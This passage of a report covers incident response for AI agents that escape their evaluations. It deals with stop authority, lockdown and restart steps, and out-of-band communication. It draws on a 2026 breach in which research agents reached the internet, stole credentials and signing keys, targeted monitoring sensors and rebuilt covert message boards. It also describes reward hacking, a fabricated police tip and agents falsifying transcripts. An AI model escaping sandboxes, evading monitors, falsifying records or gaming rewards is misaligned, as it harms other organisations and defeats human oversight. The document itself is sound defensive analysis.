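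| Who can stop the activity | Harmless alarms that lead to a stop | Real attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Any two together | 0.4% | 8.7% |
| Any three together | under 0.01% | 32% |
| All five together | almost none | 92% |

Requiring everyone to agree is a very poor way to stop an attack, even if each person is fairly competent. The choice between letting any one person order a stop and requiring two to agree is closer, and depends on the costs of a missed attack and a needless stop. Suppose one alarm in ten is real and a needless stop costs $2 million. If a missed attack costs $50 million, the expected cost per alarm is about $220,000 when one person can order a stop and $440,000 when two must agree. If a missed attack costs only $10 million, requiring two is cheaper, at about $94,000 per alarm compared with $183,000 for one.

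All this depends on the five judging independently, which colleagues rarely do, because they see the same dashboard and have heard the same explanation of what the test is for. Suppose that in 30% of real attacks all five miss the attack because they lack the same fact, and that they judge independently in the rest. Each person can still miss 40% of attacks overall, but under the any-one rule the company would miss 30% instead of 1%.

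June looks like an example of this. The on-call staff apparently did not know that agents had administrator access to Artifactory, and another colleague or two on the same shift would probably not have known either. Security staff, the researchers who run the evaluation and the engineers who maintain the shared services each know different things, so a company gains more by giving one person from each group the power to order a stop than by giving it to five people from the same team. Automated monitors built from models similar to the ones they watch may have the same weakness.

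For a restart, the arithmetic instead favors requiring all five people to agree, because the dangerous mistake is now to declare an unsafe system safe. If each person independently had a 40% chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe system, the chance that at least one would do so is 92%, while the chance that all five would is 1%. If each objected needlessly 2% of the time, requiring all five to agree would hold up about one safe restart in ten, but by then the attack has stopped and a delay does less harm.

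A company can reasonably let a junior engineer stop a run but require senior staff to approve the restart together. Those staff can still all make the same mistake. Everyone who approved OpenAI's restart on 7 July may have believed that the software fixes had solved the problem. Approvers therefore need evidence from the restart checks as well as each other's agreement.

### Pressure on the people who decide

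Large decisions tend to move up to executives, who weigh things that an on-call engineer does not. Idle processors and a delayed model cost the company money immediately, while some of the harm from letting agents run falls on others, such as Hugging Face, which had to rebuild its machines and replace its credentials. If a company counts only a quarter of the harm its agents cause, it will think it can investigate for two hours instead of half an hour in the first example above.

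A company that stops training risks losing ground to its competitors. The Insider reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after the model in training had reached the internet, and resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. Its rivals could keep training during the pause. An executive who expects rivals to do this has a reason to call an incident minor, especially when the company's lead is narrow.

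Legal risk can be a reason to stop or to hold off. A lawyer may advise stopping because ignoring a warning looks bad in court. But a formal declaration also creates a record, may trigger legal reporting deadlines and could help a future plaintiff show when the company knew. In July OpenAI worked closely with outside lawyers, and the experts it brought in, including CrowdStrike, were there to assist those lawyers. Companies often do this after a breach, partly because US law can protect work done for a lawyer from disclosure. That protection can encourage frank discussion inside the company, but it can also make it harder for outsiders to find out later who decided what.

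Reporting rules can make staff more hesitant to stop a run. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, treats response as separate from reporting, with its own purpose and timing. The slides warn against rules under which a company accidentally triggers a reporting duty by sharing safety information, against deadlines too short for proper analysis, and against assuming that a duty to report gives anyone the ability to respond. Staff have one less reason to hesitate if they can stop a run without first settling its legal classification.

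### The White House Accord and other checks

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". Each company agreed to:

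- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- designate an independent committee of its board to receive reports from these teams and auditors, and to ensure that the company fixes what they find.

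None of the four commitments mentions stopping a model or specifies who may order it. The signatories promised to have working controls and to repair faulty ones, which would help before and after an attack. They could keep these promises and still leave the decision to stop a model during an attack to the executive most worried about the schedule.

The accord is also hard to enforce. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not appoint a common auditor or agree on a single testing method, so each company can choose its own. They did agree to meet regularly to set standards. It would be useful for them to agree on common triggers for a pause, because a company that stopped would then know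 that its rivals would have to stop in the same situation.

OpenAI already had something close to the fourth layer. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards but has no veto, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A board committee can hardly convene within 30 minutes, so it is better suited to approving the thresholds in advance and reviewing alerts that staff chose not to act on. It could also vote on large restarts.

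Another approach is to require teams to earn permission to run a job. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Raj reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. When new evidence undermines the case, staff have grounds to stop the job without first proving that an attack is under way. Much depends on whether the people who approve safety cases are independent of the people who want the job to run.

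Outside auditors usually arrive late. METR and Redwood Research began work at OpenAI more than two weeks after the breach, and OpenAI kept its own response out of their review. An evaluator embedded in the company, with standing access to alerts and logs, could watch responders make decisions and ask why a run was continuing. The evaluator would still depend on the company for access, and so would need a guaranteed right to report concerns to the board or publish them.

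Staff who object to a decision but fear for their jobs may also need a protected way to go over their managers' heads. This would probably not have helped much with the agents' message board, since OpenAI's account contains no sign that anyone suppressed what one team had seen. The news seems not to have reached the leaders responsible for incident response, and a clear rule about what to pass on would have been the better remedy.

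Responders may take more care over their decisions in an incident if they expect outsiders to read about it. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on 16 September, describes how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases in which its models behave in unintended ways. OpenAI also released six reports covering the previous six months, but it still chooses which cases to publish.

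### Should the decision stay with the company?

The accord's signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and the administration agrees. The vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing".

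There is a good practical case for leaving this decision to the company. Its engineers know which jobs are running, what each is supposed to do and what will break if they stop it. They can act within seconds, whereas an official would first need somebody to explain the system. A company that had to ask permission might wait for an answer while agents spread. If a government can overrule the engineers, each side may also expect the other to act. OpenAI did pause its most capable training in September without any published order to do so.

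Although OpenAI knew its system best, it did not stop in June or wait longer before restarting in July. The company also had an interest in carrying on, and much of the risk fell on people who had no say in the decision. Both of its large pauses came after agents had already reached the internet, so they show that OpenAI will stop after a visible failure, but not that it will act on an early, ambiguous sign.

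The practical case is strongest for the first stop, when speed matters most and an unnecessary pause can do little harm. It does not justify letting the company overrule its own staff's stop, or restart on its own judgement after its agents have harmed someone else. At that point there is usually time to consult, and the company has the most to gain from a quick decision to resume. The signatories themselves left some room for this, writing that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

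## How a lockdown is carried out and lifted

Once someone at the company orders a stop, engineers have to carry it out across systems that depend on one another. They stop the affected workloads and pause similar agents, cut outbound network access, revoke credentials, isolate shared services and seal the model weights, preserving evidence as they go. They then look for anything the attacker left behind, rebuild from verified copies and test the controls before restarting. Every step can break something the company needs, and taking the steps in the wrong order can destroy evidence or give the attacker time to act.

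### The ten key practices

The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA covers most of this sequence. The table follows the National Law Review's summary of the guidance's ten practices.

| Stage | Practice | What operators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access their task needs, use single-use machines, send network traffic through a monitored gateway, build ways to terminate agents quickly |
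| Prepare | 2. Staff readiness | Score severity, run drills, open a channel for outside reports, bring in independent auditors, assess the risk before starting |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Define each agent's limits and watch the model, its software, the host machine and the network |
| Detect | 4. Securing the monitors | Keep agents away from monitors and logs, and attack the monitors in tests |
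| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserve weights, environments and logs, including actions that the controls rejected |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop affected agents, pause similar ones, revoke credentials, rebuild, remove footholds |
| Recover | 7. Containment before restart | Show that the controls work and would have caught the incident, and record the remaining risk |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notify them and share timelines and transcripts with their responders |
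| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal duties, then share AI-specific details voluntarily |
| Report | 10. Public | Publish what is appropriate, as early as feasible |

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that run agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The practices are voluntary, but lawyers writing in the National Law Review think they will probably become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. NIST also plans to revise its general incident manual, and MeriTalk reports that the new edition may have a separate part on misuse and malfunction.

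### Cutting the attacker off

When the attackers are AI agents, the first step is to stop the affected agents. Depending on the severity, the October guidance also calls for pausing similar agents, according to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automatic stop that the company built for its own tests. When a classifier detects a model aggressively probing its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

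Suddenly stopping an AI agent can corrupt the systems that depend on its work, according to Saul (2025) in the slides *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*. For example, an agent stopped halfway through updating a database may leave it half updated. Robert Saul, who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, also warns that containment sometimes causes more damage than the attacker.

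The stop may also fail. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. An instruction to stop does little if the harness still works. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost all access and are doing nothing. The drill has to include agents working as a team.

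Pausing similar agents stops many runs that have done nothing wrong. But the pause should probably also cover any agent that shares infrastructure with the misbehaving agents, even if it runs on another model. The agents that regained administrator access at OpenAI on 19 July were using material that a different model's agents had left behind.

Cutting outbound network access stops stolen data from leaving and an outside intruder from sending commands. It also interrupts any job that downloads software or calls an outside service. The cut fails if the agents can still reach an internal service that has internet access. That happened on 8 July, when agents got the newly rebuilt Artifactory to make requests for them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI now designs its network so that compromising one workload or supporting service isn't enough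 to reach the internet. Anthropic's clusters block all outbound traffic by default, which leaves fewer connections to find and close in an emergency.

Cutting the network while agents are still running may make them harder to contain. Anthropic warns its outside evaluators that agents often look for other ways to complete a challenge when the target is offline or the task is impossible. Responders should therefore stop the agents before cutting the network, or do both at once. With a human intruder, cutting the network first makes more sense, because the intruder doesn't need the company's agents to be running.

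Revoking credentials removes the access an attacker would otherwise keep after losing control of a machine, but it also locks out legitimate software that uses the same credentials. Saul finds that the accounts, keys and tokens which AI systems create often appear in no inventory, so responders can't tell what an attacker could reach with them or which part of the business will fail when they are revoked. He recommends giving each one a human owner and a tested plan for revoking it.

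Some keys are outside the company's control. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays an article sponsored by the security vendor BeyondTrust about a leak at OpenCode, which told some users of its hosted service that their keys for outside AI providers had been exposed. Users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the provider that issued a key could cancel it, and the account holder who had to request this might not know about the leak. Revoking credentials also doesn't stop an attacker who can make new ones. When OpenAI's agents stole a signing key in July, the company had to replace that key before deleting individual accounts would help much.

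TechRadar's contributor criticizes the October guidance for leaving accounts and tokens out of the layers it tells operators to monitor, even though a deployed agent acts through them. This criticism of the detection advice is fair, but it applies less to the response advice, since the guidance tells operators to revoke credentials and, as ExecutiveGov notes, refers them to a separate government report on protecting identity tokens.

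Isolating a shared service closes routes between workloads that are supposed to be separate, but it also stops every job that uses the service, so responders are tempted to leave it running. Saul gives the example of a company that takes down its own product by isolating the database its AI system searches. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop discussed containing an agent by restricting its permissions as well as isolating its machine. This would let some shared services keep running, but only if the company knows every permission the agent has.

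### Sealing the weights

The company seals a model's weights by blocking anyone from copying or running them. An attacker then can't run the model on the company's processors, and a misbehaving model can't restart in another job. Products and research that depend on the model also stop.

The company shouldn't delete the weights, because investigators need them. Anthropic has been rerunning its models in altered versions of the tests that went wrong and examining their internal state to find out whether the models had detected that they were on the real internet. That work requires a preserved copy in a closed environment. Sealing the weights fails when a company has lost track of its copies, as OpenAI apparently had when it found another version of its July model still running.

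A lockdown doesn't affect copies of the model held elsewhere, whether they were stolen or the developer released the model openly. The developer can ask a partner to delete a copy, but it can't make a thief do so. Governments and the owners of the machines holding the remaining copies have to deal with them.

### Speed against evidence

Switching off a machine may erase whatever was in its memory, but making a full copy first gives the attacker more time. As a compromise, responders can disconnect the machine and freeze it without erasing anything, though this works only if the attacker cannot do further harm on the machine itself.

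A better solution is to store the evidence elsewhere beforehand. Saul warns in the slides that a company will have logs of prompts, model versions and agents' decisions after an incident only if it was already collecting them. This matters even more for a company that follows the first of the ten practices and runs agents on single-use machines, because the evidence can disappear with the machine. If the company keeps tamper-resistant logs on a separate system, responders can stop an agent at once and lose little evidence.

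Companies also have to keep their logs long enough to examine incidents that are discovered late. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and that it went undetected for 72 days. A company that deleted its logs after 30 or 60 days could have had nothing left to examine. Long retention may conflict with privacy rules and a company's own deletion schedules, and the National Law Review's contributors advise settling those conflicts before an incident.

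The October guidance also calls for humans to verify the key facts and for models from outside the suspect model's family to cross-check them. The METR and Redwood reviewers did not do this cross-check when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack in which it had taken part.

A partial lockdown can alert a human intruder, who may then switch to another account or start destroying evidence. Responders therefore sometimes watch quietly until they have found every route, then close them all together. This gives the intruder hours or days of further access, which is too long when the intruders are fast agents. At OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets in a single afternoon. Against agents, responders would usually do better to cut off as much access as they can immediately and repeat the search for routes afterwards.

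OpenAI's repairs of 5 July were a partial lockdown, although the company did not think of them that way. The security team removed the agents' tools, including a message board that rebuilding Artifactory happened to erase. OpenAI then gave similar agents the same kind of difficult tasks, so they still had reasons to build such tools, and they had a new board by 8 July.

### Clearing out and rebuilding

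An attacker may leave a foothold, such as a hidden account, altered code or a covert communication channel, to get back in later. Searching for footholds one at a time is unreliable. If an attacker has left 20, and responders have a 95% chance of finding each, independently of the others, they will find all 20 only about 36% of the time.

Rebuilding is safer because it removes footholds that nobody has found. Under the October guidance, operators should start from verified copies of the weights, the harness, the software images and the tool settings. This takes time, and the company may lose recent work. The copies can also be compromised. OpenAI's agents had been writing files into Artifactory since May, so a backup from June would probably have contained some of them. Responders need a copy from before the intrusion, but they may not yet know when it began.

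Even a clean copy can have the flaw that let the attacker in, so operators should also fix that flaw, or report it to the software's maker, before reconnecting anything.

### Testing and restarting

Before agents run again, the operator should check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. The guidance also suggests replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. A replay is a useful minimum, but it tests the controls only against an attack the company already understands.

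Anthropic now asks its evaluation partners to look for unknown weaknesses by letting the model under test try to escape. The model first examines the configuration, then tries to break out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the test runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies accept this kind of testing only where an agent that exceeds its instructions could not harm critical systems.

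Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that each task can be solved. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the July breach came from those 198. If OpenAI had set them aside, it would have removed much of what kept the agents searching, without changing its network.

If an incident happens during training, the model may have learned the bad behaviour, and restarting from the latest checkpoint would preserve it. Losing a few days of training by going back further is better than discovering the problem after release. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that its model Mythos Preview was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks. The company discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned this, and changed the tasks.

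A new monitor can also lead a model to hide its misbehaviour if training rewards the model whenever it avoids detection. The October guidance therefore calls for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the original behaviour nor makes later misbehaviour harder to detect. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training for this reason, but has not published evidence of how well the change works.

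Restarting everything at once is risky even when the attacker has gone. In an ordinary outage of its public service, OpenAI had used a circuit breaker to pause part of the system that assigns processors to models. Automated software kept queuing changes based on out-of-date information. When the breaker was released, all the changes ran at once, which took offline many of the programs that serve models and disrupted service for about 30 minutes. After a lockdown, a company should clear such queues first and then restart systems in small groups, so that it can tell which group caused any new problem.

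Under the guidance, the senior leaders who approve a restart record their decision and the risk they have accepted. This makes it harder to claim later that nobody knew about the risk. The record is of little use, however, unless the leaders can see which tests failed and which were skipped.

### Keeping a public service running

A company can usually stop a research run without anyone outside noticing. When attackers misuse or compromise a model that customers depend on, the company has reason to try narrower measures before shutting it down. The consultancy RockCyber lists five options: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, disabling a capability, forbidding certain uses and shutting the model down. It advises authorising them in advance, because a measure that still needs a meeting to approve it isn't a working control.

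Throttling, or limiting the rate of requests, slows attacks that need many requests but does little against an attack that needs only one. It also hurts the heaviest legitimate users most. Suspending users is more precise if the company knows which ones are attacking, but an attacker can return under another account, and the suspended account may belong to a customer whose login the attacker stole. Disabling a capability, such as running code, blocks everyone who needs it, including customers whose products depend on it.

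Falling back to an older model keeps some service going. This helps if the fault is in the new model, but not if the attacker has compromised the login system or servers that both models use. OpenAI's half-hour outage affected several generations of its models at once, so customers can't assume that an older model from the same company is an independent backup. Saul also warns that reverting can break dependent services. A full shutdown causes the most disruption, but responders can order it before they understand how the attack works.

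Saul recommends deciding beforehand what the business would lose under each option and who has authority to accept that loss. Most of the loss may fall on customers, however, who have no say in the decision. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended its latest models amid restrictions from the Trump administration. It had opened one of them, Mythos, to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Some customers used the models to find and fix security weaknesses. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that dozens of security leaders had warned that the restrictions could weaken American defences.

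Their objection has some merit, because attackers using other models lost nothing. Whether it outweighs the danger depends on how much harm people could do by misusing the suspended model, which is hard for customers to judge. Customers can prepare for a suspension by keeping a second supplier or a manual procedure and testing it beforehand.

### Utilities that have to keep running

CISA's CI Fortify guidance of May 2026 asks utilities to keep running while isolated from outside networks, because essential services such as water supply can't stop. A utility therefore has to plan for staff to work without outside connections, including any AI service they normally use. For an AI developer, isolation is mostly a way to stop work safely, since a laboratory can leave an experiment switched off for a month.

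Help Net Security's *The checklist problem behind critical infrastructure cyber safety* (2026) describes the engineering conflict behind this difference. Computer security often locks a system down to protect data, while physical equipment may need to release pressure or leave a manual control available. The article reports research from George Mason University and gives several cases where the secure choice was dangerous. Electronic door latches failed during fires and trapped people inside. In 2023, strict account lockouts kept operators out of building controls during emergencies.

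An AI data centre's processors can stop during a lockdown, but its cooling, fire protection and doors have to keep working. If responders revoke every credential on the site, they may lock out the engineers who run the cooling. Building controls therefore need separate accounts and a manual override that still works during the lockdown.

US policy has offered operators little help with recovery. The George Mason researchers examined 292 policy documents from 2000 to 2025 and found eight recovery obligations for systems that control physical processes. Seven of the eight required operators only to notify the government of a failure.

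### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI carried out the largest known stops of AI work between July and September 2026. Each stop left some work running, and none locked down a whole company.

| Work paused | Trigger | Duration and latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: all cyber evaluations | Transcripts suggested that Claude models had reached the internet | Began 23 July; internal tests paused briefly, external tests running again by 31 August |
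| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | The same incidents | Several weeks; most had resumed by 31 August, some remained paused |
| OpenAI: frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools able to reach the internet | The Hugging Face breach | Began in July; resumed one workload at a time, with many still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The breach, and signs of dangerous hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra | Two weeks; over by 18 August |
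| OpenAI: tool-using work on its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet in September | Training resumed on 1 October, with the models disconnected from the internet |

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. This prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing transcripts on 23 July, and it stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. But the earliest incidents it found dated from April. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the tests had finished. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the evaluations might have continued for longer.

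Both companies had to build new controls before they could restart, which helps explain why the pauses lasted weeks. Anthropic resumed external tests after asking partners to adopt stricter practices, including real-time monitoring and a check of the sandbox before every evaluation. Prompts must now include an instruction not to use the internet, because a model told that it has no access may treat real systems as simulated. OpenAI moved workloads into more isolated environments, starting with safety and alignment research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

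It is hard to tell how well these restarts went. Anthropic discovered the false tip to the Philadelphia police in late September, about four weeks after it announced that most work was running again. The tip may have come from work outside the paused evaluations, but it shows that a review lasting several weeks can miss a serious event. At OpenAI, a model reached the internet again within weeks of the August changes, and the company had to pause a wider range of work.

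Almost all the information about the pauses comes from the two companies. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), for example, relies on Anthropic's post. Anthropic said in August that it planned an independent review with METR. Without such a review, outsiders can't check whether the paused work stopped or whether the company met its own conditions for resuming.

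Anthropic also tried a planned pause before any of these emergencies. In April 2026, it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month because it was producing new tasks faster than it could check them. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the tasks and put those back only after fixing them. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

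## Coordinating a response when the responders' own systems are compromised

A lockdown takes many people, who normally talk through the company's chat, log in through its identity system and follow events through its logs and monitors. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for several such systems at both Hugging Face and OpenAI. An attacker with that kind of access may be able to read the responders' plans, alter their evidence or give orders in a colleague's name.

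### What responders lose

When an attacker gets into the chat system, responders can no longer plan in secret. Microsoft reported in 2022 that the criminal group Lapsus$ had sometimes joined its victims' crisis calls and chat discussions to learn how they were responding. An intruder who reads that the team will isolate a server at noon can leave that server before then.

An attacker who controls the identity system can create accounts or take over existing ones, so an account's name no longer proves who is using it.

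An attacker can delete log entries, add false ones or switch off monitoring alarms. Responders then can't tell whether a lack of alerts means the attack is over.

Losing several systems at once is worse because responders use each one to check the others. A responder who doubts the logs would normally message a colleague, and one who doubts that the reply came from that colleague would check the login records. If the attacker controls the logs, the messaging system and the login records, neither check works.

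### What the agents obtained in July

At 21:06 on 11 July, agents confirmed that they had a working token for a user of Hugging Face's messaging platform, about sixteen and a half hours after they first extracted data from the company's servers. By 16:28 the next day, they held every type of token the platform used. OpenAI lists the platform among the services that its research model accessed, but does not report that agents read or posted any messages.

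The agents had other ways to learn about the company. They found a token for its identity provider, enrolled an outside machine in its private network and opened a storage area named for the memory of "moon-bot", apparently an internal assistant. Hugging Face has not published the time of its first alert, so it is unclear whether its staff were already discussing the attack in chat. If they were, the agents may have been able to follow the discussion, but no published evidence shows that they did.

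OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 on 19 July. By 14:43, agents had obtained credentials for the tool's sensors, the programs that collect data from individual machines. Such credentials might let an attacker send false data or, if they carry wider rights, tamper with the sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them or that its monitoring data changed. The agents also tested what they could do with credentials for the identity system.

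OpenAI's event table suggests that evidence may have been lost that afternoon. At 17:11 someone deleted computing environments and storage volumes that agents had created. Responders did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37, so the agents probably deleted them, though the table doesn't identify who was responsible.

OpenAI may have discovered the theft of the sensor credentials only when it later reconstructed the day's events. Responders can't wait for proof that an attacker has reached their monitors, since much of that proof would have to come from the monitors. It is safer to assume the monitors are compromised as soon as an attacker appears to have administrator access to nearby systems.

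### Finding another way to talk

An out-of-band channel is a way to communicate without relying on the systems under attack. Many apparent backups do not qualify. A second chat application is no help if staff log in to it with the same company account, and internet phones stop working when responders cut the network. Staff mobile phones may also be exposed if the company manages them centrally.

A company can test a backup channel by listing everything the channel depends on, including the login, the network, the device, the supplier and the region where the supplier's servers are, and then making the same list for its normal chat. The failure of anything on both lists could disable both channels at once.

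The company has to create the backup accounts in advance, because during an attack it can't be sure whom it is inviting. It should switch to them even if it only suspects that an attacker has access to the chat or identity system, since a needless switch causes only a few minutes of confusion.

The company should keep the contact list on paper, or on a device that never connects to the company's network. The list should give each responder's role, personal telephone number and deputy, and record who may order a stop, approve a restart or speak to the authorities. It should also include suppliers, outside lawyers, police contacts and security teams at other AI developers. Hugging Face needed Modal's help to shut out the agents, and a company in that position loses time if it first has to find the right person. Someone should ring every number a few times a year to check that it works. The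 company should limit copies of the list, because an impostor could use it to choose whom to imitate.

Verified call-backs help confirm who is speaking. Someone who receives a sensitive request ends the conversation and calls the supposed sender on the number in the offline list. A number given in the message can't be trusted, because an impostor would supply their own. Software can imitate a familiar voice, so the two people may also need an agreed phrase that has never passed through the company's systems.

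When responders receive an order to pause a job, they should usually pause it first and then call to verify the order, because a false one does little harm beyond idle time. They should call first if the request is to release a key, restore an account or restart agents, because a false request could let the attacker back in. They should also call first about any shutdown that is dangerous in itself, such as turning off the cooling.

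### A worked example

Suppose that an AI developer has agreed on this order of channels.

| Order | Channel | Reason to abandon it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company chat | Any sign of outside access to the chat or identity system |
| 2 | Separate messaging service, with its own accounts, on phones the company does not manage | A participant fails a call-back, or the service goes down |
| 3 | Mobile calls to numbers on the printed list | The network fails, or a caller does not know the agreed phrase |
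| 4 | Meeting in a named room, with written messages carried by hand | None, since this is the last resort |

At 02:10 on a Saturday, the monitoring system reports that an unknown account is creating chat tokens. The on-call engineer has authority to pause the affected jobs and does so. She says nothing in the company chat and posts a prearranged word on the separate messaging service to call in the other responders. By 02:20 three of the four have joined, and she phones the last one using the printed list.

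At 02:35 an account in the head of security's name joins the second channel and asks for the recovery key to the log archive. One of the responders rings the head of security, who was asleep and has sent nothing. The team must assume that an outsider is reading the channel. Everyone leaves it, and the engineer rings each person in turn. She doesn't post a link to a conference call, because the impostor would see it too.

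At 03:05 the team agrees to cut the cluster off from the network and phones the data centre manager with the order. The manager, who has a copy of the printed list, rings back to confirm the order and carries it out. If the mobile network had failed, a responder would have driven there with written instructions from two people on the list.

Throughout the night, one person keeps a handwritten record of each decision, when it was made, and who made it. The team still doesn't know whether the impostor was a person or an agent, but it hasn't needed to. Calling people one at a time is slow, so the responders should set up a new messaging group, with new accounts on clean devices, as soon as they can.

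### Protecting the evidence

A separate channel protects the responders' conversation, but they also need records they can trust. The simplest way to protect those records is to copy each log entry immediately to an archive that runs under different accounts. The machine that sends the entries can add to the archive but can't change or delete anything in it.

A hash chain makes later changes visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different one. For each new entry, the archive calculates:

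hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any that follows. An attacker who controls the whole archive could recalculate all of them, so the company also sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party, perhaps once a minute. The attacker can then rewrite only about the last minute of entries without detection.

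The chain shows that nobody has altered an entry since the archive received it, but the entry may have been false from the start. An attacker with stolen sensor credentials might be able to submit invented entries, which the archive would seal along with the real ones. To catch these, responders have to compare records from sources that don't share credentials, such as the machine's own log and the network's record of its connections. Agents' own transcripts can also be false. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs shown to its monitors.

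When there are too many records to read, AI models can summarise them, but people and unrelated models need to cross-check the summaries, as the October guidance calls for. People can start with a random sample. If a model has described 17,600 actions, and a reviewer compares 300 of the descriptions with the raw logs and finds no errors, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Up to about 176 descriptions could still be wrong, and one of them could concern the theft of a signing key. A person should therefore also check every finding that a decision depends on, such as a claim that no stolen credential still works.

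### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face's responders recovered logs from the outside sandbox that the agents had been using as a base. According to the company's summary, which Schneier reproduces, they sorted the agents' actions into about 6,280 clusters. They matched these with records from Hugging Face's own servers, then used an AI model to decode most of the material that the agents had split up and encrypted.

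This work established whether the agents had reached customer data, which was still unknown when Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. By the time the company published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July, it had narrowed the affected customer content to five datasets, all apparently connected with the evaluations the agents were trying to pass.

The agents had full administrator rights in the environment the recovered logs came from, so they could have altered the logs. The logs' match with Hugging Face's records makes the reconstruction much more credible, but it can't rule out actions that left no trace in either place. The company claims only to have covered the actions it could recover.

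Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models that it reached over the internet. noze and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identify these as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone studying attack code from someone planning to use it. Hugging Face then used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own hardware. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, meaning that anyone can download its weights.

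Hugging Face says this choice also kept attacker data and stolen credentials from leaving its systems. That can be true only of the work with GLM-5.2, because the earlier requests had to reach the commercial providers before the safeguards could block them. Hugging Face does not say whether those requests contained live credentials. Its claim that AI cut the analysis from days to hours is plausible for a record of this size, but no outsider has checked it.

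Hugging Face's account of how it detected the attack has changed more. In its July disclosure, it credited AI-assisted monitoring with revealing the breach by correlating separate signals. According to noze, Hugging Face acknowledged in its later technical report that this correlation was missing while the attack was running, and that the system had ranked the alerts too low. Hugging Face did stop the agents, so someone must have noticed before the attack ended. Most likely, the monitoring picked up the individual signs but connected them late.

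Hugging Face sensibly advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but preparing two unrelated models would be better. At the time of its own incident, Hugging Face thought the attacker might be using an open-weight model. If that model had been GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used for its analysis, the company would have relied on the same model as the attacker.

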